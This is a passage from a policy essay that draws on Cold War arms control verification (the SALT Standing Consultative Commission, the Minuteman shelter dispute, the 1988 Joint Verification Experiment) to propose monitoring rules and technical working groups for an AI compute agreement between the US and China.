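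### Two duties that protected the satellites

American planners chose limits they could check from a distance. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that they had shifted their attention from missiles to launchers in 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor. The Soviets had rejected an earlier proposal in 1964, officially because it would have required extensive inspections. Graybeal suspected that they also disliked negotiating while they were behind. An AI agreement involves a similar choice, since buildings and chips are easier to watch than models.

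The ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement then barred each country from interfering with the other's NTM and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The concealment ban did not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

Disputes about concealment soon followed. During 1974 the Americans saw a substantial increase in Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programmes. It did not stop them verifying the agreements, but the increase worried them and they raised it. By early 1975 they no longer saw the concealment expanding. Two years later the Soviets put a large net over a test silo they were converting. The Americans objected that a cover could hide an increase in the silo's size, which SALT I restricted. The Soviets denied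 that the rule applied, but later removed the net.

The shelters over American Minuteman silos caused a longer argument. Since 1962 the United States had protected building work from the weather with covers of 300 or 700 square feet, and from 1973 it used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called the shelters deliberate concealment. The Americans denied it, but cut the shelters' size by almost half after a review in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. The two sides then agreed, in a common understanding attached to SALT II, not to cover silos with shelters that impeded verification, a rule that applied whatever the shelter's purpose.

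### Who watches and who judges

In the American government, intelligence agencies did the monitoring and reported how well they could monitor, while policymakers handled verification and decided how to respond. Graybeal thought the agencies had to avoid a reputation for favoring or opposing the treaty, because otherwise nobody would trust their findings.

The same division would make sense for AI. An agency might report that a Chinese site uses 14 megawatts and probably holds about 10,000 advanced chips. Policymakers would then have to compare this with China's declarations and decide how much doubt they could accept.

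How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. Graybeal told the senators that opinions on "adequate" verification varied with opinions on deterrence. Someone who believed a small nuclear force was enough to deter Moscow could tolerate gaps in monitoring that would alarm someone who thought deterrence was fragile. People disagree about AI in a similar way. If a secret training run would give a country only a few months' commercial lead, its rival could accept a fair chance of missing it. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they want evidence good enough to stop even one attempt.

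Intelligence agencies also get things wrong. In 1975 the Soviets reported that they were 23 submarine missile launchers over 740. American analysts had expected a figure of six, but the CIA later confirmed the Soviet number. That year the United States also investigated whether the Soviets had tried to blind American satellites, perhaps with lasers. Analysts traced the suspected attacks to large fires along broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter in the SCC. An unexplained source of heat could cause a similar mistake about a data centre, so a government should have a second kind of evidence before it questions the other side.

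### Asking without revealing the source

Graybeal warned the senators not to let the Soviets use the SCC for intelligence collection. A careless question could reveal how the United States had learned something, or how much it had missed. He considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating. The public also needed some confidence in that monitoring, but he thought protecting sources should come first.

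His example of a sensitive question that the Americans had asked safely was the SA-5 radar case described earlier. Graybeal defended their delay in raising it, saying that a government had to be sure of its facts and think several moves ahead, as in chess. According to the State Department's account, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, the American case rested on indications that the radar may have followed missiles as they re-entered the atmosphere near a test range. The account does not explain how the Americans obtained these indications.

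A question of that kind was enough because the Soviets knew what their own radar had been doing, so the Americans did not have to prove it. But the Americans could not see its purpose. The Soviets might have been measuring their own missile tests, which the treaty allowed, or taking a first step towards turning an air-defence system into a missile defence. A real conversion would have required much more testing and visible changes to other equipment. Those changes never appeared, which was reassuring. A data centre would be less reassuring in this way, because its chips can change tasks without any outward sign.

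Graybeal expected more trouble over telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test. Complaining that the Soviets were hiding a particular channel would reveal that the Americans had been listening to it and needed it. But he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising or defending a complaint. If its security was at stake, it could still show its photographs, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis.

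In an AI commission, questions about small sites would usually reveal the most about the asker's sources. Commercial satellites can photograph a campus with 100,000 chips, so a question about one reveals little. If the United States asked about 1,000 chips in a warehouse in Chengdu, Beijing might conclude that a satellite was unlikely to have found them and start looking for an informer. The American delegation could instead ask about all of a particular distributor's imports, or wait until a public record gave it another reason to ask. Either would take time, and a training run might finish in the meantime.

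The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could make this problem worse. It relies on governments to send intelligence to the agreement's technical body, which must keep it secure but must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese site would therefore reach Beijing. Intelligence services that share information commonly let the supplier decide who else may see it, as the draft's commentary notes. A commission should apply that rule to tips as well as to the data that governments exchange.

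### What a government could find out by itself

The most systematic account of the evidence available for AI comes from Baker and colleagues, who describe six layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do
2. network taps between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use, combined with repeating some of the declared work
4. programmes that protect and encourage whistleblowers
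5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence, including human sources, hacking and intercepted signals

Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance by itself, so using several would provide a backup if one failed. The first three need equipment at the other side's data centres, and interviews need its permission. Whistleblowers can approach a foreign government without permission, but they take a much greater risk if their own government has not promised to protect them. National intelligence is therefore the only layer a government could operate entirely alone. Baker and colleagues say it has plenty of precedent, but they also call it more adversarial than the other layers, hard for third parties to check and of unclear effectiveness.

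Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, like open-source information, as a less robust supplement to the six layers. Satellites had a much larger role under SALT I.

The scheme also separates four questions that a government needs to answer: whether declared work took place as described, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether declared chips also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere. Remote evidence helps most with finding undeclared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four its rival checked worst, so a good search for secret sites would achieve little if that government could freely break the rules at known ones.

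Later in 2025, Scher and colleagues rated sources of evidence by the size of the cluster (a group of connected chips) that one country was trying to find in another. They measured size in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them against a government that was hiding chips.

| Evidence | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
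| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | some use | – | – |
| Electricity use | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Chip supply records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Human intelligence and interviews | some use | some use | some use | some use | some use |
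| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

Large data centres are conspicuous because of their size, their electrical substations and the heat they give off. Their transmission lines show up even in public satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. Hiding the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a large power supply, might work better. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to rule this out.

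Supply records could reveal much smaller clusters. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced step in printing chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider following chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

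The United States would have an advantage because it can demand records from Nvidia and ask allied governments for help. It would have more difficulty tracking chips that Huawei makes and sells within China. Smuggled chips would also be hard to track. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for one of the world's larger clusters.

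Human sources can help detect a secret project of any size, because people have to install the cooling, repair the servers and write the training code. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so a rival might notice if dozens of well-known researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs at the same time. Their draft agreement would protect people who reported violations, offer them asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence. People inside a secret state project would find it hard to rely on these promises. Baker and colleagues note that the usefulness of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

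The two countries would also have unequal access to public information. In 1979 Frank Church asked how the Soviets could check that the United States was no longer using its old Titan missile silos. Graybeal answered that they had satellites, could read the county's property records, and could drive to a silo and look. Buchheim added that the Soviets would never admit that a treaty provided for verification by reading *Time* magazine. China could learn a lot about American data centres from building permits and company reports, but might still insist on formal declarations.

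### How visible a training run would be

Suppose the agreement banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves half of that in practice, it contributes 4.945 × 10^14 operations a second, so

seconds needed = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 4.945 × 10^14).

A thousand chips would take about two million seconds, or 23 days. Each chip uses 700 watts. The last column of the table below doubles this as a rough allowance for servers, networking and cooling.

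| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Power, chips only | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | 11 kW | 22 kW |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years | 0.7 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 234 days | 7 MW | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 70 MW | 140 MW |

Training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, would halve these times. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, so they estimate that 16 chips would take two years.

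A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 790 megawatt-hours however many chips the developer uses. Using fewer chips spreads that energy over a longer time, which makes the site harder to notice. Sixteen chips need no more power than a common type of electric-car charger, but they would take four years to train the model, which would be badly out of date by then. Satellites would probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but the run would take only 2.3 days and would look like any other busy period there.

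The 1,000-chip cluster is the most worrying. It could finish in 23 days and fit in an ordinary industrial building. It would draw 1.4 megawatts, about the average demand of a thousand American homes.

Remote monitoring would work much better with a cap of 10^26 FLOP than with one of 10^24. A violator would need nearly 80,000 H100s and more than 100 megawatts to finish a 10^26 FLOP run within a month. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so many runs that broke a cap of 10^24 would be too small for the scheme to cover.

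A government could hide a large training run by spreading it over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, but each would need only about 7 megawatts. Analysts might see all twenty in satellite images and have no reason to connect them. Slow links between the sites would delay the training, though a government determined to cheat might accept that. It could also hide a cluster inside a known data centre, since an extra 1,000 chips would raise the power use of a 100,000-chip site by only 1 per cent.

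Heat and power also reveal little about what chips are doing. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a thermal image can at best show how hard a site is working. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even direct measurements of power use could reliably separate training from other work if a capable government were trying to deceive the inspectors. Inspectors might do better if they could see the code for a while, but that would require the other side's cooperation.

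Algorithmic advances would make the problem harder every year. At the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a little over five months, with no difference visible in satellite images. More efficient chips would also reduce the power needed. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on both algorithms and chips, which would be much harder to police than a limit on large data centres. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold a fixed limit on computation or ability forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

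An AI commission should therefore expect remote evidence to raise more questions than it settles. Such evidence could show that a large site was missing from a declaration, or that a declared site used far more power than its chips required.

### What a ban on concealment would mean for companies

The draft by Scher and colleagues copies the two duties of 1972 almost word for word but leaves out the exception for current practices. Without that exception, much ordinary commercial security could look like concealment. Companies encrypt their communications and make employees sign confidentiality agreements, and some buy land through a subsidiary so that competitors won't notice. Limiting the ban to "deliberate" concealment would not solve the problem, because the foreign agency trying to monitor a developer may also be trying to steal its models, and measures taken deliberately to prevent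 the theft would also block the monitoring.

Restoring the exception would help for a time, but it would be hard to apply to an industry whose security is changing quickly. The Minuteman shelters caused trouble partly because they were a new and larger version of an old practice.

The SALT II wording on shelters suggests a better test, which is whether a measure prevents the other side from checking a rule. SALT II treated telemetry the same way, banning the deliberate denial of missile-test data only when it impeded verification. The United States had not regarded Soviet encoding of such data as a violation of SALT I, because it had not impeded verification. An AI agreement verified by counting chips and measuring power could allow encryption but prohibit false meter readings.

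Graybeal was glad that SALT I had not defined deliberate concealment precisely. The vague wording let the United States challenge whatever it came across without revealing which information it needed. This argument is weaker for AI because private companies would have to follow the rule, and a security engineer can't wait for the commission's next session to learn whether a new encryption system is legal.

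The agreement could therefore list which common practices it permits and which it prohibits, although neither government has proposed this. It might permit fences, encryption, software repairs and secrecy about customers, but prohibit disguising a data centre as another kind of building, falsifying shipping records or moving chips just before a count. The draft by Scher and colleagues already bars governments from splitting up clusters to avoid its limits and from punishing whistleblowers. Companies might object that revealing their data centres' locations would make them easier to attack. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

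The agreement should also exclude hacking from the methods it protects, so that companies can fix security holes without breaking the duty not to interfere. The draft requires governments to use NTM in line with international law, but this would not settle whether hacking is protected, because governments disagree about how that law applies to spying. Both governments would no doubt continue to hack each other's developers, but neither could complain to the commission when a company blocked its attempts.

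## Setting up technical working groups

Engineers would have to help write a list of permitted security practices, because few diplomats could judge whether a new encryption system blocks a meter the parties have agreed to use. The arms control commissions had specialists for similar work, who wrote rules for destroying missile silos and chose equipment for reading missile-test data. In 1988 American and Soviet physicists went further, with each team measuring a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site.

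### Rules for dismantling launchers

The 1972 agreements left the SCC to decide how each side should dismantle old weapons. By November 1973 the two delegations had joint drafts, with brackets around the disputed wording, but they could not finish them without input from Washington. Kissinger's advisers Jan Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt complained in a memorandum that the commission had been meeting for over two weeks and the American commissioner still had no instructions (National Security Council, *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974*, 1974).

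Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also described a disagreement with the Pentagon's staff, who wanted the Soviets to destroy the underground control bunkers at old silo sites. The two advisers replied that this would be expensive for the Soviets and would not make a site take longer to bring back into use. By focusing on how long that would take, they turned a political argument into something engineers could estimate. The final text did not require either side to destroy the bunkers at silo sites.

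The finished procedures left little room for two honest people to disagree:

- At an open launch site, the owner had to make unusable an area of the pad at least 20 metres across, centred on the launch stand.
- At a silo, the owner had to remove the doors and the top structure and leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth.
- A shipyard had to take apart an old missile submarine in the open and leave the launch-tube hatches open throughout.
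- A new submarine's sea trials began on the day it first moved under its own power outside the harbour where its builders had worked on it.

Satellites could check the first three. The fourth determined when the dismantling deadlines began, so both sides could tell when the Soviets fell behind in 1976. The commission wrote separate procedures for ABM systems. Washington allowed its commissioner to accept the Soviet wording on the remaining ABM dismantling questions, but did not want rules for replacing ABM components discussed at the next session.

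The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) describe the last night of drafting. At 11 p.m. on 18 June, the Soviet commissioner presented new wording from Moscow that specified which shipyards could dismantle submarines. Graybeal, the US commissioner, added two words. The commissioners confirmed that "plants" meant shipyards and that the American Atlantic coast included the Gulf coast. At 1:45 a.m. their staff began matching the English and Russian texts, and the commissioners initialled the documents soon afterwards. The experts had done nearly all the work before that night, but the wording on shipyards had still needed Moscow's approval.

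### Machines for reading missile data

START I required each side to give the other tapes of the telemetry from its missile tests. The tapes could not be used without the right machine, so the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's sixth agreement covered the supply and installation of playback equipment. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* also required the supplier to provide the manuals, but not to translate them. The rules for inspectors were just as detailed: the US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* (2002) allowed each Soviet team equipment including five 30-metre measuring tapes and four plumb bobs.

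New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) took up the same problem in stages. The two sides first demonstrated their equipment to each other, then settled the procedure for later demonstrations in *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (BCC, 2012). On the same day, the BCC decided that each side would share telemetry from one launch it had made in 2011 (BCC, 2012). An agreement that September listed the playback devices each side could acquire, specifying the manufacturer (BCC, 2012).

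Neither side depended on this telemetry exchange to check compliance with the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes US Defense Secretary Robert Gates as saying that the United States did not need telemetry to monitor compliance, and the Center values the exchange for its transparency. The exchange probably also gave the engineers a fairly safe subject to work on together.

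### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union said they were observing it from 1976, but they did not ratify it until 1990. The main official reason for the delay was the difficulty of measuring the yield of tests.

Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres. Analysts converted the strength of the waves into a yield with a formula of this form:

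magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site.

A and B came from earlier explosions of known size, many of them in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet test looked larger than an equal test in Nevada. Applying the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 gave 300 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine explained in *The Politics of Verification* (1993).

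In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel accepted that estimates of the yields of Soviet tests needed a correction. To be safe, it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. American estimates therefore stayed too high, and the US government spent most of the 1980s accusing Moscow of "likely" violations.

Random error was a separate problem. American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine point out that analysts could have reduced this error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of *n* independent methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, then

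combined factor = K^(1/√n).

Combining two independent methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, put the uncertainty of the best seismic methods at a factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site had been calibrated with explosions of known yield.

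President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, which American scientists had first used in 1976. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Close to the explosion, the speed of the shock wave is roughly proportional to

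√(yield ÷ distance³).

The engineers therefore have to know the distance very accurately. If they think the cable is 11 metres from the bomb and it is really 10, their estimate of the yield will be about a third too high (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). For a 150-kiloton test, that is an error of 50 kilotons, the same figure van der Vink and Paine give for a one-metre mistake. The engineers also need samples of the local rock, because the shock wave moves differently in granite than in softer stone.

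Delegations discussed the two methods in Geneva from 1986. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of American participants, the physicist Don Eilers recalled that for a year and a half they mostly looked at one another across the table. In September 1987 the two foreign ministers proposed full negotiations on a joint experiment. In January 1988 twenty Americans flew to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, the first Americans to visit a Soviet test site. Soviet specialists went to Nevada later that month. The ministers signed the agreement for the experiment in Moscow in May, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

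The United States exploded its device, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union exploded Shagan at Semipalatinsk in September. At each site both sides lowered cables to measure the shock wave and also took seismic readings. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the plan was for each side to test both methods and share the data. Before Kearsarge, the physicists had worried that their measurements of the rock might differ too much for them to agree on a yield, but their first results, compared in July, matched closely. When they exchanged the cable data a few weeks after the explosion, the yields also agreed well.

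In one embarrassing result, CORRTEX measured the American test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic stations, using the method Washington distrusted, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The CORRTEX figures were within the method's stated error of 30 per cent, and neither government treated them as a violation. The treaty's supporting documents already allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

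The experiment led to a detailed protocol, signed in June 1990, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. Soviet teams later used the new rules to measure American tests. The Americans could not do the same, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

Van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed by the experiment than the participants were. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the weaknesses of seismic monitoring to delay a complete test ban, and promoted CORRTEX partly because it could not have verified one. CORRTEX uses a cable that is useful only if the other side announces its test in advance. The US government also refused to release the yield data from the Soviet test, so independent seismologists could not use it to check their own methods. The experiment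 did show that two rival laboratories could agree on a measurement, though it is doubtful that they needed that particular one.

### Why the experts could agree

The groups had narrow questions. The SCC's specialists had to decide what a dismantled silo should look like, not how many missiles the Soviet Union needed. In 1988 the physicists asked how large one explosion was. The answers were physical quantities, so someone could usually find the cause of a disagreement, such as the wrong distance or a poor model of the rock.

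The same people also kept returning to the talks. Eilers had faced the Soviet physicists Vadim Simonenko and Nikolai Voloshin in the test-ban talks of the 1970s and met them again in 1986. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in 1988, was a deputy minister by October 1990 but still spent three days in Moscow negotiating the details of devices to stop the measuring cables from picking up bomb secrets. Familiarity made it easier to raise awkward points, though the Americans at the round table were describing their own success and may have overrated their friendships.

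The Geneva talks had good experts and a measurable quantity, but produced nothing until the foreign ministers stepped in. An AI group would likewise need a commissioner, or someone more senior, who wanted its answer.

The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) turned these habits into rules. It created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, separate from the New START body of the same name, and a small Coordinating Group for each test that the other side chose to monitor. The group had to meet within 25 days of the request. The visitors then had 15 days to list the measurements they wanted, and the two sides had ten more days to agree on a schedule. At the end, both team leaders signed a factual report, in which the visitors could record anything still unclear and the hosts could reply. Urgent questions that the group could not agree on went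 straight to the commission.

### Four groups for AI

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing similar yet exists for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems. This is a strong objection to a group that tries to measure danger, but it applies much less to one that counts chips or operations. The four groups below are inferences from the arms control cases, and neither government has proposed them in this form. The subgroups that Godek and Elmgren want for a US–China dialogue could take on some of their tasks.

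**Training compute.** This group would write the rule for counting FLOP. An estimate based on the chips' running time may differ from one based on the numbers of weights and tokens, even when nobody is cheating. For example, a common way of saving memory makes the chips repeat part of the calculation, which can add a third to their work without changing the finished model. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by weights and tokens would then be nearly 1.07 × 10^26 by running time, so it would be under a cap of 10^26 by the first method and over it by the second. The group would also have to decide how to treat failed runs, later rounds of training, and models trained on another model's output.

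**Chips.** A count needs a common unit, because chips differ in speed. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If a Chinese chip matched it on 16-bit numbers but was no faster on 8-bit numbers, 10,000 of them would count as 10,000 H100s by 16-bit speed and 5,000 by 8-bit speed. The group would publish a conversion table and update it as new chips appeared. It could also write the equivalent of the SCC's dismantling rules, stating how thoroughly an owner must destroy a chip before it leaves the count.

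**Evaluation methods.** The lack of agreed units is most serious here. Unlike a kiloton, which is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, a test score depends on the instructions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of its tries, one laboratory might report 10 per cent. Another that allowed 20 independent tries and counted any success would report 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. The group could run both laboratories' tests on the same publicly available model and work out why the scores differed. This would be useful even if it never produced a common measure of danger.

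A working group could help define what belongs in the US–China incident channel by writing 20 short imaginary cases and having each delegation decide separately which ones a government should report. If both sides chose half the cases at random, they would agree on about ten, so agreement on 12 would be weak evidence that they shared a definition. The cases they disagreed on would show the drafters where the definition was unclear.

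### A sample charter

The draft below is for the compute group. It borrows the timetable of the 1990 protocol and the idea of measuring the same event at both sides' sites. The joint run trains a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, a thousand H100s would finish the run in about 27 hours.

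1. Question: What rule should the commission use to count the FLOP in a training run, and how large an error should it expect? The group does not discuss what the limit should be or whether anyone has broken it.
2. Members: Each government names five people, including a head who serves for at least three years. Nobody may work for a developer of advanced models. Developers' engineers may explain the equipment at their own sites.
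3. Data allowed: The group uses a published model design, public training text and code that the two sides have written together. It may record chip activity, power use and running time during the joint runs. It may not collect a company's models, code or customer records.
4. Joint runs: Each side hosts one run on chips of its choice. Both teams measure both runs and give the commissioners sealed estimates before they compare results.
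5. Deadlines: The group meets within 25 days of its creation. Each visiting team lists the measurements it wants within 15 days of that meeting, and the two sides agree a schedule within another ten. They finish both runs within six months and report within nine.
6. Product: The group delivers a counting rule of no more than ten pages, with a worked example and an error range. Both heads sign a factual report that includes any remaining disagreements.
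7. Unsettled questions: If the heads cannot settle a question within ten working days, they send it to the commissioners. The rule takes effect only when both commissioners adopt it.

The sealed estimates would stop one team from adjusting its figure to match the other's. The charter calls for an error range because some readings will fall just above any real cap, as happened with Kearsarge. If two independent methods each had an uncertainty factor of 1.3, their combined factor would be about 1.2. Under a cap of 10^26, a reading of 1.1 × 10^26 would then justify a question but would not prove a breach. The commission should decide how to treat such readings before it gets one from a real company.

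The group could copy a precaution for its measuring equipment from the 1990 protocol, under which the visitors could bring two identical sets. The hosts picked one for use and had up to 30 days to inspect the other.

### Where technical work would fall short

Joint testing could spread the abilities that the agreement is meant to control. The physicists could measure a bomb's yield without learning its design, and the protocol barred visitors from seeking access to the inside of the canister or bringing personal computers to the site. But in a good test of whether a model can break into a power company's network, anyone watching would see the instructions and tools that get the best performance out of the model.

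The history of the nuclear laboratories gives some reason for this worry. Max Fowler of Los Alamos said he enjoyed his friendship with the Soviet physicist Alexander Pavlovskii, but that each was also trying to get information from the other. American scientists had already built a copy of Pavlovskii's high-energy generator at the US Air Force's request. They worked from published reports rather than a joint project, but close contact could have made copying easier. An evaluation group should therefore start by testing harmless skills, such as repairing ordinary software, and use only models that anyone can download.

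Political leaders could also ignore a technical answer. The limit of 150 kilotons had little to do with measurement. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow in 1974, and Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. Administration officials called the study flawed but gave no evidence when a House committee asked for it. An AI group might likewise agree on a fair way to count chips, and one government might then reject it because the count made its industry look too large.

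Publicising technical findings early may help a little. Drawing on the ratification of three arms control treaties, Hafemeister concluded that technical issues are much less political at the end if they are presented early. A working group on compute could brief legislators on its counting rule before any treaty reached them, when fewer people would know which side the rule favoured.

The incident exercise could come first, since the two governments have already agreed on the channel and it needs no inspections, company data or new treaty. The joint training runs could follow, because models of that size are already public and neither side would learn much that it could use against the other. Chip counting could begin with the conversion table and move on to real data centres once an agreement gave inspectors the right to enter. The two sides should wait to compare tests for dangerous abilities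 until they can get similar results on tests for harmless ones.

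## Taking a compliance question from suspicion to settlement

When a measurement looks wrong, a government still has to decide whether to ask about it, how to ask, and when to accept the answer. The United States developed a routine for this in the 1970s. The State Department described much of it in a 1979 report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing on SALT I. With the commission's own regulations, it gives this sequence:

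1. Intelligence analysts compared what they collected with the terms of the agreements and reported anything that might not fit.
2. A working group from the agencies concerned checked the facts and recommended what to do.
3. The president decided whether to raise the question.
4. The American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart about it, before the session if possible. Between sessions he could write to him or ask for an extra meeting.
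5. The two sides exchanged formal statements that their capitals had approved. For the most sensitive subjects, the Soviet commissioner preferred a small meeting with only the deputies and executive secretaries.
6. The accused side changed its practice or gave an explanation that the other could check, or the two agreed on clearer wording.
7. The side that had asked dropped the question, keeping the right to reopen it, or took it to a higher level.

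The SCC's regulations set no deadline for any of these steps.

### Three cases from the 1970s

The question of the unfamiliar Soviet silos of 1973, which American analysts called III-X, took almost four years to settle. Washington first asked about them that June, and the two governments exchanged several notes before the Americans took the case to a special session of the SCC in January 1975. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, told President Ford that the Americans were worried because the silos had quick-opening doors, like those of a missile silo, and because the Soviets had not destroyed the launch control centres that the new silos were supposedly replacing. The Americans had told the Soviets they would be satisfied if the Soviets destroyed the old centres and redesigned the doors. The Soviets answered that American satellites could already confirm what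 the silos were for.

Ford and his advisers discussed the case on 5 March, and the minutes of the National Security Council (1975) show that few of them expected to find missiles. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and a lot of electronics, which would be a very expensive disguise. William Colby, the director of the CIA, thought it would take six months to strip out a silo and install a missile. If the Soviets built one of these silos for every group of launchers, they would have about 150 they could convert. Colby also admitted that nobody could prove the silos would never hold missiles. The United States closed the case in early 1977, once it was satisfied that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control.

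Senator Gordon Humphrey later complained that the government had taken seven years to resolve the matter, counting from 1970, when the first such silos appeared. Everard replies that the Americans asked about the silos added in early 1973 within three to six months of detecting them, and that the SCC held only eight routine meetings over the next four years. This answers the charge that the Americans hesitated, but it also shows that cases move slowly through a body that meets twice a year.

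The Americans raised Soviet concealment at the same special session. They had seen canvas and netting over equipment at missile test sites, sheds over the railway tracks at a missile factory, and covers over sections of submarine hulls. The Soviets had also made dummy submarines, including a rubber one. The American delegation asked the Soviets to stop the concealment at three test ranges and a shipyard. The Soviets replied that they could not find one of the activities and that SALT I did not cover test ranges. However, Kissinger told Ford that they might already have cut back. The concealment did stop expanding, so the Soviets had apparently changed their behaviour without conceding anything.

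In the third case it was the Soviets who complained, about the shelters over American Minuteman silos. At the special session, the Americans offered to modify the shelters as part of settling the other questions. In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification. The Americans then used smaller shelters and considered the matter closed, but the Soviets said these still impeded verification. In November 1978 the Soviets raised the issue again in the SALT II talks, arguing that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles. The United States gave up the shelters six months later.

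### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar 22 storeys tall under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide missile defence, so the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the American negotiating instructions in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. But the treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in space.

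*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes an exchange in the SCC, based on a leaked secret report. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty, and asked the Soviets to stop construction until the two sides had resolved the dispute. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track manned spacecraft, among other things. Ellis answered that it could not follow their launches or landings because of its position and direction.

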